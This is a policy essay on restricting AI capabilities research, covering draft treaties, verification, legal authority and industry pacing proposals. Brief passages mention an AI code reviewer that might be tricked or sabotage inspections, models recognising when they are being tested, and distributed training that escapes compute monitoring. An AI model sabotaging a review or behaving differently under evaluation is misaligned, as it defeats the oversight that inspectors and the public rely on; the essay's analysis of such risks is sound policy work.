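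Secrecy did visible harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how dire speculation spread while the affected algorithms remained unnamed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to establish ownership, fell by almost 14% at one point on 3 December and went below $50,000 the next day for the first time in more than two years. Soghoian worries that panic will also push organisations into rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down.

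### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

On 6 December VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. The same day, Reuters reported pauses at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, citing two unnamed people. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that the NSA was considering security clearances, a first look at findings, and ways to stop commercial AI users from finding weaknesses in encryption. On 8 December Barrett reported that the NSA disputed having asked for a pause.

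The companies' statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause, but the companies argued that testing encryption gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would have had little reason to argue this if nobody had proposed restrictions. The evidence that somebody in government pressed for less research is therefore fairly good, but it is still unclear whether the NSA made a formal request and whether every company complied.

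Most published reactions to the proposed rules were hostile. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts said the rules would harm national security. Soghoian thinks telling laboratories to stop is unwise and won't work. Soghoian also wants cryptographers briefed and free to speak, and wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, rather than the NSA to speak for the government. VandeHei, by contrast, saw the government's response as smart and proactive.

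Supporters of a pause reasonably argue that stolen notes on a weakness could help an attacker before most organisations have replaced their encryption, and that a laboratory has fewer new results to steal once it stops work. But a pause prevents researchers from learning which other systems are weak, and it has no effect on laboratories outside the United States.

### How do AI training methods compare?

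| | Nuclear physics, 1939–40 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2011–12 | Cryptography, 2026 | AI training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable actors** | A few laboratories in several countries | Dozens of laboratories, soon hundreds | Dozens of laboratories | At least two companies, perhaps some states | Many can find a method, few can use it at the largest scale |
| **Rare materials** | Uranium, and pure graphite or heavy water | None | Virus samples, secure laboratories | Leading AI models | Few chips to find many methods, huge numbers to exploit them |
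| **Commercial value** | Small at the time | Small at first | Small | Small for attacks, large for secure systems | Enormous |
| **Clarity of harm** | Clear | Speculative | Clear in kind, disputed in size | Clear | Disputed |
| **Defence** | None | Containment | Partial (vaccines, drugs) | New encryption standards | Partial |

Joliot's refusal ended the first agreement to withhold nuclear research, even though only a few groups had to take part. Secrecy worked better from the summer of 1940, after Germany had occupied France. The remaining participants were mostly in Britain and the United States and had an obvious common enemy. AI research involves far more people, and they have no common enemy. Chinese developers could undo an American agreement as Joliot did, by continuing to publish.

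**Rare materials.** In the long run, controlling uranium and plutonium did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than keeping the physics secret. The US government published a general account of how it had made the bomb in August 1945, but the difficulty of obtaining the material still kept most countries from building one. AI chips play a similar but weaker role, because better training methods may have been cutting the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold every year, and no new bomb design can reduce the plutonium needed at that rate. Researchers also need few chips to find many of these methods, as Barnett's count showed.

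The biologists at Asilomar gave up a few months of research and very little money. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of them worked in public institutions and could speak freely. Researchers at AI companies, by contrast, often own shares whose value depends on the next model. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants, and the 2025 order on pathogens relies on the same threat. That threat would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research.

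Scientists at Asilomar accepted a pause over dangers that nobody had demonstrated, which is encouraging for supporters of restriction. They could then test those dangers in small, contained experiments and relax the rules as the evidence came in. Similar tests in AI could miss the danger, because small training runs can understate what a method does at full scale. In the bird flu case, the same board gave opposite advice within about three months, which shows how uncertain expert judgement can be.

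**Existence of a defence.** Secrecy is most useful when defenders have something to finish before the secret gets out. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance each year of finding an encryption weakness on their own. If an organisation needs four years to replace its encryption, the chance that they find it in time to attack is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years replacing their own encryption but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If they need seven months, the chance falls to about 12%. Other organisations may take much longer, and new encryption may not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. But withholding the details gives everyone time to install a known remedy.

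Nobody has a comparable remedy for a training method that makes AI much more capable. Under the same assumption, outsiders would have an 89% chance of finding the method within ten years, and safety researchers might not be ready by then. A company that withholds it gains time, as the cryptographers do, but doesn't know how much time it needs. The cryptographic episode is good evidence that AI companies can keep a result secret for some months, but it therefore gives only weak support to the idea that secrecy would solve the problem of a remaining breakthrough.

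Some of these procedures apply to AI better than the overall results do. Journals or an independent archive could record the date of a withheld AI paper, as physics journals did in the 1940s, so that its authors would not lose credit to someone who published sooner. Anyone who wants to share a method only with safety researchers needs to decide beforehand who may read it and how they will protect it, which the bird flu board had not done. The choice of reviewer also matters, because the NSA might want to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it, and a government that sees a powerful training method first might likewise prefer to use it.

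## How would a ban define and detect forbidden AI research?

The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 could name the experiments they were pausing. A ban on AI capabilities research would need a definition that covers breakthroughs that haven't been made yet without covering most of machine learning, and rival countries would need a way to check that nobody is secretly doing the banned research. The most detailed attempt is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would put the United States and China in charge and limit both training runs and research. Its numbers are best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

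### The limits on training

Under the draft, training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. Training GPT-3 would have needed approval, and training DeepSeek-V3 would have been illegal. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, many with downloadable weights. Governments couldn't stop people from using those models, but they could forbid large modifications.

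Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident.

The agreement's international staff, the Coalition Technical Body, could authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine. It would also keep a list of approved techniques, and developers could use only those in runs above 10²² FLOP, which is about a week on 16 chips. This list may matter more than any definition of forbidden research, because somebody who found a remaining breakthrough in a few small experiments couldn't legally use it in a run above that limit until the technical body had approved it.

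### What the draft restricts

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training across scattered computers that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute limits
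- better ways of making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general cognitive abilities toward superintelligence. Because Claude is a general-purpose model, work on a much better successor would be restricted even if the developer cared only about mathematics.

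The technical body's Research Controls division would classify all restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Countries would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research, punish people who did it, and stop anyone from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The draft doesn't say which category each of the four kinds of work belongs in. It leaves that to the division, which would have a representative from every member country.

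The division could also change the boundaries as the field changes. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

This flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what the next important method will look like, but it leaves researchers unsure what is legal. Scher and colleagues add to the uncertainty in the draft's commentary, where they write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. The article itself covers only significant or dramatic gains. Most machine learning papers aim at some gain, so the commentary's scope would restrict much of the field rather than the few papers a year that the article might cover.

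### Two other treaty texts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much the same structure but restricts more. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable, or more efficient to develop or use, however small the gain. It also restricts training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Its article on research has no exemption for applications, though a two-thirds majority of the treaty's 15-member council could exempt medical and other training runs from the compute limits.

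The treaty's definition leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. The treaty would therefore restrict continual learning through parameter changes, but not the notes and files that agents in commercial products already keep. MIRI's later draft has the technical body watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has the oldest and broadest definition. It defines an "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in AI methods that reduces the computing, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or that improves AI capabilities. The treaty does not forbid these improvements, but it does ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries must review this cap at least once a year, because better algorithms will reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs.

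Miotti's approach avoids policing ideas, but the cap may soon become hard to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, governments would have to lower the cap to 10²¹ FLOP within three years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in less than a day.

### Four test cases

None of the three texts has been in force, so nobody knows how officials would interpret them. The table gives the most natural reading of each.

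| Research result | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better optimizer | Probably unrestricted | Restricted | An algorithmic improvement, but legal |
| A medical imaging model | Legal and encouraged | Probably unrestricted | Legal below the compute cap |
| A method for training across distant computers | Restricted if it would help to escape monitoring | Restricted | Legal |
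| An interpretability result that speeds up training | Restricted if the gain is dramatic | Restricted | An algorithmic improvement, but legal |

**The optimizer** shows why results are hard to judge one at a time. Suppose a new rule for adjusting parameters cuts the training compute for a given ability by a quarter. That gain is modest, but ten independent improvements of the same size would cut compute by a factor of about 18 (1/0.75¹⁰), more than the 7.2 that one estimate credits to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that such gains overlap, so the real total would be smaller. The list of approved techniques would keep all ten out of large runs until the technical body accepted them.

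**The medical imaging model** is the easiest case unless its designers invent a method with general uses. The U-Net, a network that researchers in Freiburg published in 2015 to outline cells in microscope images, later became the core of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A research division that reviewed only the stated application would have missed the design's wider potential. If it reviewed every new design in medical AI, the exemption would save researchers little trouble.

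**Training across distant computers** is the case that both MIRI's draft and Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty address most directly. A compute limit is easier to enforce if large training runs need large buildings full of chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes simulations in which distributed training, on hardware too dispersed to trigger monitoring, exceeded every existing or proposed compute limit. Such training would be expensive, and the paper recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers to counter it. But hospitals use related methods to train a shared model without exchanging patients' records. MIRI's draft could allow that work, because it restricts only methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty names distributed training without that condition.

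**The interpretability result** is the most awkward case. Neither of the agreement's articles on research exempts safety research, and both apply according to a result's effect, regardless of its author's intent. Yet Scher and colleagues suggest that governments should lift the halt only after alignment researchers have had years of success, so the agreement depends on this research going well. Classifying it as controlled would let it continue under supervision.

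If a safety researcher accidentally discovered a much faster way to train models, the draft would have them report it through a secure national channel to the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative. The technical body would also have to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so a method too dangerous to publish would reach the two governments best able to use it. Scher and colleagues suggest handling secrets the way intelligence agencies do, so that few people see each one, but this is hard to reconcile with telling both governments everything.

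### Three kinds of violator and 28 ways to catch them

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called checking a research ban "one of our big question marks". In his June 2026 study, he asks how governments could tell whether anyone was doing forbidden research, but takes no position on exactly which research to forbid.

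The study considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and perhaps hidden data centres. An established organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, would have the most skill but would generally obey the law. Rogue academics and others with few resources might carry on out of conviction, though they would probably progress slowly unless they found a new paradigm. Inspectors would know where to find the established organisations but might not know that a secret project existed.

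Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

| Target | Number | Examples | Judged especially useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Automated code review |
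| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training data, limits on which models chips may run | Review of training runs, monitoring of what models are used for |
| The spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for algorithms and for AI that can do research | None singled out |

Five of the 28 measures, including speeches by national leaders and lessons for researchers, aren't really verification, but Scher thinks they would still make other countries more confident. Some of the rest have discouraging precedents. Scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, although the CIA and NSA require them. Restricting chips to approved models resembles the copy protection on films and music, which has often failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand inspections at short notice, but no country has ever done so.

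### How whistleblowing would work

Under the draft agreement, an engineer who discovers that a company or government is training a model in an undeclared data centre could report it to the technical body or to a member government, anonymously if they wished. Countries would have to protect the engineer and their family from dismissal, threats and prosecution. Confidentiality agreements could not be enforced against such a report, and member countries would offer asylum. Scher would also offer financial rewards if possible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In the draft, Scher and colleagues were warier of rewards because they could look like payment for betraying one's country.

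A secret is harder to keep in a large project. If each member had an independent 1% chance per year of reporting the project, one with 20 people would have an even chance of staying secret for about three and a half years, but one with 200 for only about four months. The risk of exposure might still deter a government that feared its rivals' reaction. MIRI regards whistleblower protection as the easiest measure to introduce, since it needs no new technology.

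A credible report could lead to an inspection if every member of the agreement's Executive Council consented, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty requires only a majority of its 15-member council, which makes inspections easier to approve but probably makes the treaty less attractive to the two governments whose support matters most.

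The draft also contradicts itself in a way that could endanger whistleblowers. The technical body must protect their identities, but it must also give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered. An engineer who exposed a secret American or Chinese project might be identified to the government that ran it.

### How inspectors would review code and training runs

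For organisations that accept inspection, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI reviewer would read all of a company's production and research code, and possibly its experiment logs and documents. It would report only findings relevant to the ban, such as a program containing a novel training algorithm. Human inspectors would look at the company's secrets only to follow up a warning. They would need proof that the review took place every time, and good reason to believe that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer and that it wasn't sabotaging the process.

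Even an accurate reviewer could produce too many warnings. Suppose companies make a million code changes a year, and 100 of them contain forbidden research. If the reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others, inspectors would receive about 10,000 warnings, of which only 90 would be genuine. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01%, inspectors would receive about 190 warnings, nearly half of them genuine. Such a low error rate would be hard to reach while people disagree about what counts as a dramatic improvement.

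Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check that the code used only approved techniques, and both would have to agree in writing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities seemed worrying. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

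Scher rates this review highly because a new method becomes most valuable on large clusters, and inspectors would be watching nearly all of them. People might discover a method on a few undeclared chips, but they would usually want a large cluster to exploit it. The review can't detect work that stays on undeclared chips.

The technical body would also test models trained under the agreement. If models of the same size became more capable from year to year, methods or data must have improved despite the ban. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

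### Small experiments

The main technical objection to a ban is that much of the research needs too little equipment for anyone to notice. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100 GPUs. Scher accepts this finding and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

He replies that finding an idea is only part of the work. Many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and these use more chips and are easier to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the right skills, and most of them would probably stop if the work became a crime. Researchers also tend to write down their ideas and results, so investigators with a search warrant could find evidence long after an experiment had finished.

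This is a good reply for methods like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. It is much weaker for a method that works on ordinary consumer hardware, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Nobody would need a monitored cluster to use such a method, so reviewing large training runs would offer no protection.

### AI systems that do the research

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. Their draft agreement therefore lets people keep running those models and focuses on preventing new training. That judgement is already out of date. By October 2026, METR estimated, with uncertainty, that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from using AI in research. An agreement signed now would have to control what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues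 had hoped to avoid because such controls would be more invasive.

Scher mainly proposes monitoring what the models do. Software would scan users' requests, the model's tool use and its answers for restricted research. Companies already scan for other forbidden uses, so adding one more would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covers everything would be much harder. Since a model needs relatively few chips to run, the monitoring would have to include almost every relevant cluster. MIRI has developed a classifier that can recognise training from a chip's memory use and power consumption without reading any data, but distinguishing AI research from other uses of a finished model is a different problem.

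Another option is to prevent anyone from developing AI that can do such research. Scher gives the example of a rule that would limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. This would probably make new models much worse at programming, one of the most valuable uses of AI. It also wouldn't affect the capable models that companies already have.

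Automation also weakens checks that rely on people. A project that once needed 200 researchers might need only a handful of people to look after the machines, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer people for inspectors to interview. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem for any research ban, especially once AI can do the research, because a violator would then need only chips.

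### Judging research before anyone knows the result

Inspectors can rarely tell why someone is doing an experiment, and the draft agreement mostly doesn't require them to. It treats unauthorised training that breaks the limits as aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer says. Whether research is forbidden depends on what its results would do.

That creates a new difficulty, because researchers often don't know what their results will do. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their plans in advance, with automated screening to keep delays short. This would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make excuses less plausible, since forbidden work could continue only if reviewers made a mistake or somebody avoided registration. But Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

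Small training runs can understate a method's effect in large ones, which makes the prediction even harder. The only conclusive test might be a training run that the agreement forbids. The Research Controls division would have to guess from small experiments, and its errors would either block useful work or let a dangerous method through.

### Surveillance and repression

The powers needed to enforce a research ban would also be useful to a government that wanted to control its scientists. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in their organisations. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would also track researchers' whereabouts. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers and secured workplaces that ban personal devices. Scher and colleagues also write that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest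 that countries explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Scher acknowledges that governments could use these tools to repress political opponents, suppress legitimate research or surveil people excessively. Even well-meaning officials might apply them badly and damage research the ban doesn't cover. He prefers whistleblowing partly because it intrudes on few people, and automated review because it could keep most information private.

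Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is far more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also argue that a research ban could prevent wider surveillance later. If better methods eventually made ordinary computers dangerous, governments might try to monitor everyone's machines, whereas a ban would mostly affect specialists. To limit abuse, they recommend shared international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

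The comparison is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but to those who doubt it, the surveillance is a certain harm that prevents a speculative danger. Some of the safeguards also protect governments that hide research. A researcher's own government may sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but a scientist who knows about a secret state project is unlikely to describe it in front of that state's representatives.

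A gentler way to keep specialists away from forbidden work is to fund them to do other research. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which supported former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful research so that they would have less reason to sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers are much better paid, so a similar programme would cost more per person, but it would give them a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on fear of punishment. The draft gives researchers little legal protection if officials get a decision wrong. They can ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change a boundary, but only governments can raise a formal dispute.

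## Who can restrict AI research, and who should?

The people with the legal power to restrict research are often not those with the best claim to decide. A company may lawfully keep its methods secret, but nobody elected its directors to decide how much danger the public should accept. The United Nations General Assembly represents nearly every country but can't stop an experiment. The mismatch is especially awkward in AI because the people who would recognise a remaining breakthrough first mostly stand to profit from it.

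### Authors and laboratories

An author can stop a paper more easily than anyone else, by not submitting it. Authors know their method well but seldom know how it would perform in a training run they can't afford. University authors answer mainly to colleagues and hiring committees, who reward publication. Company researchers usually sign over their inventions to their employer, so they can refuse to write a paper but can't stop the company from using the method.

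A laboratory can stop its own experiments, papers, training runs and releases, and it has the best evidence about them, but it answers mainly to its owners. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so people whom a model might harm cannot sue on that basis unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need a combined stake of at least 2% or $2 million, whichever is less.

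The laboratories have asked others to share the decision. After the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes the July letter from AI company staff as a request for the option to slow down later, with a third party's support. OpenAI had already written in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

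### Conferences and funders

Conference organisers see thousands of new results and could reject a dangerous paper. But they are mostly volunteers who change from year to year, they answer to the researchers who submit, and a paper is often public as a preprint before they read it.

Public funders, unlike most outsiders, learn about research before it happens, because applicants describe it in their proposals. An agency could decline to pay for research on training across scattered computers, or require review before publication as a condition of a grant. It also answers to an elected government. But it has no such influence over work it does not fund, and frontier laboratories raise their money from investors and customers.

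### American law: papers

In American law, a prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it is made. Courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, because they keep the public from ever hearing the speech. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. Justice Potter Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

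The government did better in 1979, when it won a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Robert Warren, a federal judge, issued the order in March, reasoning that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. The editors refused security clearances, which would have bound them to secrecy, so their lawyers couldn't discuss some of the evidence with them. In September, while the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The order had lasted about six months, and no appeals court ever ruled on whether it was lawful.

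Warren relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which had no counterpart in the Pentagon Papers case. The Act defines Restricted Data as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Officials read this as applying to an idea from the moment someone thinks of it, which is why people call such information "born secret".

No similar statute covers AI. Under ordinary classification rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They could classify a training method that a company developed under a secret defence contract, but not one that a start-up developed with its own money. Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, and the courts would then have to decide whether it was constitutional. The government would probably struggle to show that a paper on continual learning would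 cause immediate damage, because somebody would first have to train a powerful model with the method and lose control of it. It would have a better case against publishing a recipe for dangerous AI that worked on any gaming computer.

Three other rules come closer to AI research but leave most of it alone.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret if disclosure would harm national security. An inventor who violates the order risks up to two years in prison. Each order lasts a year but can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. More than 6,000 orders are in force. A laboratory can avoid the system by not applying for a patent, and a company that prefers trade secrets would not apply anyway.

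National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, set the policy for federally funded research at universities and laboratories. Under this policy, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. The directive discourages vague intermediate labels such as "sensitive". Because it is only presidential policy, a president could replace it.

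**Export controls** follow the same principle. They can apply when a company sends controlled technology abroad or shows it to a foreign employee in the United States, but they exclude published information and research that its authors are free to publish. This is perverse for anyone worried about remaining breakthroughs, because officials may be able to control who receives a company's secret method but lose that power once the company publishes it for everyone, including foreign governments.

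### American law: experiments

The government has more freedom to regulate what people do than what they say. A training run is an activity, like flying an aircraft or handling a virus, and Congress could require a licence for it. But a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts would therefore apply a stricter test to a law against publishing the code for a new training method than to a law against running that code on 10,000 chips.

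*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a study from September 2025, considers both the licensing of models and the classification of research. It treats the Constitution as a serious constraint on each, but not as a bar to regulation. Licensing looks easier to defend than classification, provided officials apply clear criteria and companies can appeal. A ban on small experiments would be harder to defend than licensing but easier than classification. It regulates conduct, but if the government imposed it out of fear of the ideas the experiments might produce, opponents could object that it was really suppressing speech.

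Most people would consider a six-month delay to a paper less drastic than a ban on the underlying research, but an American court would probably examine the delay more sceptically. The delay may therefore be harder to impose by law.

Officials can use existing powers forcefully when there is a product or a secret model to control. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, writes that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. Fable models later returned to the market. The episode shows that officials can act quickly without a new law, but that the result can be blunt, since a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans.

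Policy can change just as quickly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that in January 2025 President Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and that in July his administration described AI as a race best won by leaving companies alone. By mid-2026 the same administration had set up voluntary reviews of models before release. A company planning several years of research can't rely on either position lasting.

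### European and Chinese law

The European Union's AI Act exempts most research. It doesn't cover models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, or research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The second exemption doesn't apply to tests in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses. Separately, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of scientific research.

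The Act's rules on general-purpose models come closest to regulating research. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The company must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. None of these rules would prevent a laboratory from discovering a much better method with 10²¹ FLOP and publishing it.

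China's 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. A revised cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, promises state support for basic AI research and algorithms, along with closer monitoring of risks. But Chinese officials can still intervene earlier. Ethics rules from 2023 require organisations doing sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee, and certain projects need a second review by outside experts. Those projects include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake. The categories reflect worries about social order and particular applications, so a better general training method might not need the second review.

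The Chinese state can also treat scientific information as a state secret, and it requires licences to export some AI techniques, including those for recommending content to individual users. Companies have little chance of challenging such decisions in an independent court. The government could probably stop a paper or a project faster than any democratic government could, even though China's written laws leave AI research about as free as Europe's do. It has had little reason to do so, because publishing has helped Chinese developers attract users and talent.

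### An international body

An international body could reach laboratories in rival countries, which no national government can do alone, but it would have only the powers its members gave it. Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses published scientific literature to look for signs of secret nuclear work, and that inspectors could monitor AI publications in the same way. This would require little intrusion, but it would not detect methods that a laboratory keeps secret.

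No international body has the power to restrict AI research. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it can only assess evidence. In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but neither government would give up any decision-making power by joining it. MIRI's draft treaty would let international staff classify research, but the US and China would keep the final say on the most important questions.

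| Decision-maker | Can stop | Knows | Answers to | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Their own papers | The method, seldom its effect at scale | Employers, colleagues | Somebody else publishes |
| Laboratories | Their own research, training and releases | More than anyone else | Mainly shareholders | Competition, self-interest |
| Conferences | Acceptance of a paper | What authors submit | Researchers | The preprint is already public |
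| Public funders | Work that needs their money | Plans before work begins | Governments | Private money |
| National governments | Much that happens at home, within constitutional limits | What companies disclose and spies find out | Voters, in democracies | Delay, abuse, foreign rivals |
| International body | Whatever its members allow | What inspectors may see | Member governments | Vetoes, countries that stay out |

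### Amodei's speed limit and government testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei set out a role for government in stages. He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a compute threshold would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or government-licensed private organisations could do the testing, and the government could block the release of any model found to pose unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted to confine that power to the four dangers and to guard against political favouritism.

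The November proposals go further. Parekh lists risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and tests that could block internal training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, much as supervisors work inside banks. Capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a stronger model until its safety and security had improved to match. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

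The speed limit is the only part that deals directly with how research is done. It would impose a wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model could be used to help improve the next one. Congress would set the rule, and somebody would have to judge which models count as significantly more capable. Human researchers could still pursue any idea they liked, with help from older models. Under Anthropic's own 14-day version, the new model can also do safety and security work during the wait. Since safety research often improves capabilities too, a regulator would have to decide which experiments count as safety work, which Anthropic can currently decide for itself.

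Critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, so 14-day waits would total 84 days. Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. In Gould and Bostock's modelling, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

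Federal and state governments would also have to agree on who decides. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states be stricter in most areas. Anthropic's legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposes overriding state laws unless Congress first passes an adequate federal one. According to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's plan from June would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". State laws so far mostly require companies to disclose their safety practices, so none of these arrangements would by itself stop a line of research.

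### Pachocki's common limits

Under Pachocki's proposal, the developers would jointly set the limit, based partly on pretraining loss, and the safety milestone they must reach before passing it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The limit would restrict training, but companies could keep looking for better methods in the meantime.

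Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and one company's software produces 20% more tokens. If the first model scores 0.80 per token, the second scores

0.80 / 1.2 ≈ 0.67.

The first would seem well short of the 0.68–0.70 range where OpenAI expects new abilities, while the second would seem past it. OpenAI staff replied that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that the figures are easy to adjust. That is true, since companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. The example still shows why a company shouldn't write the standard that others use to judge it.

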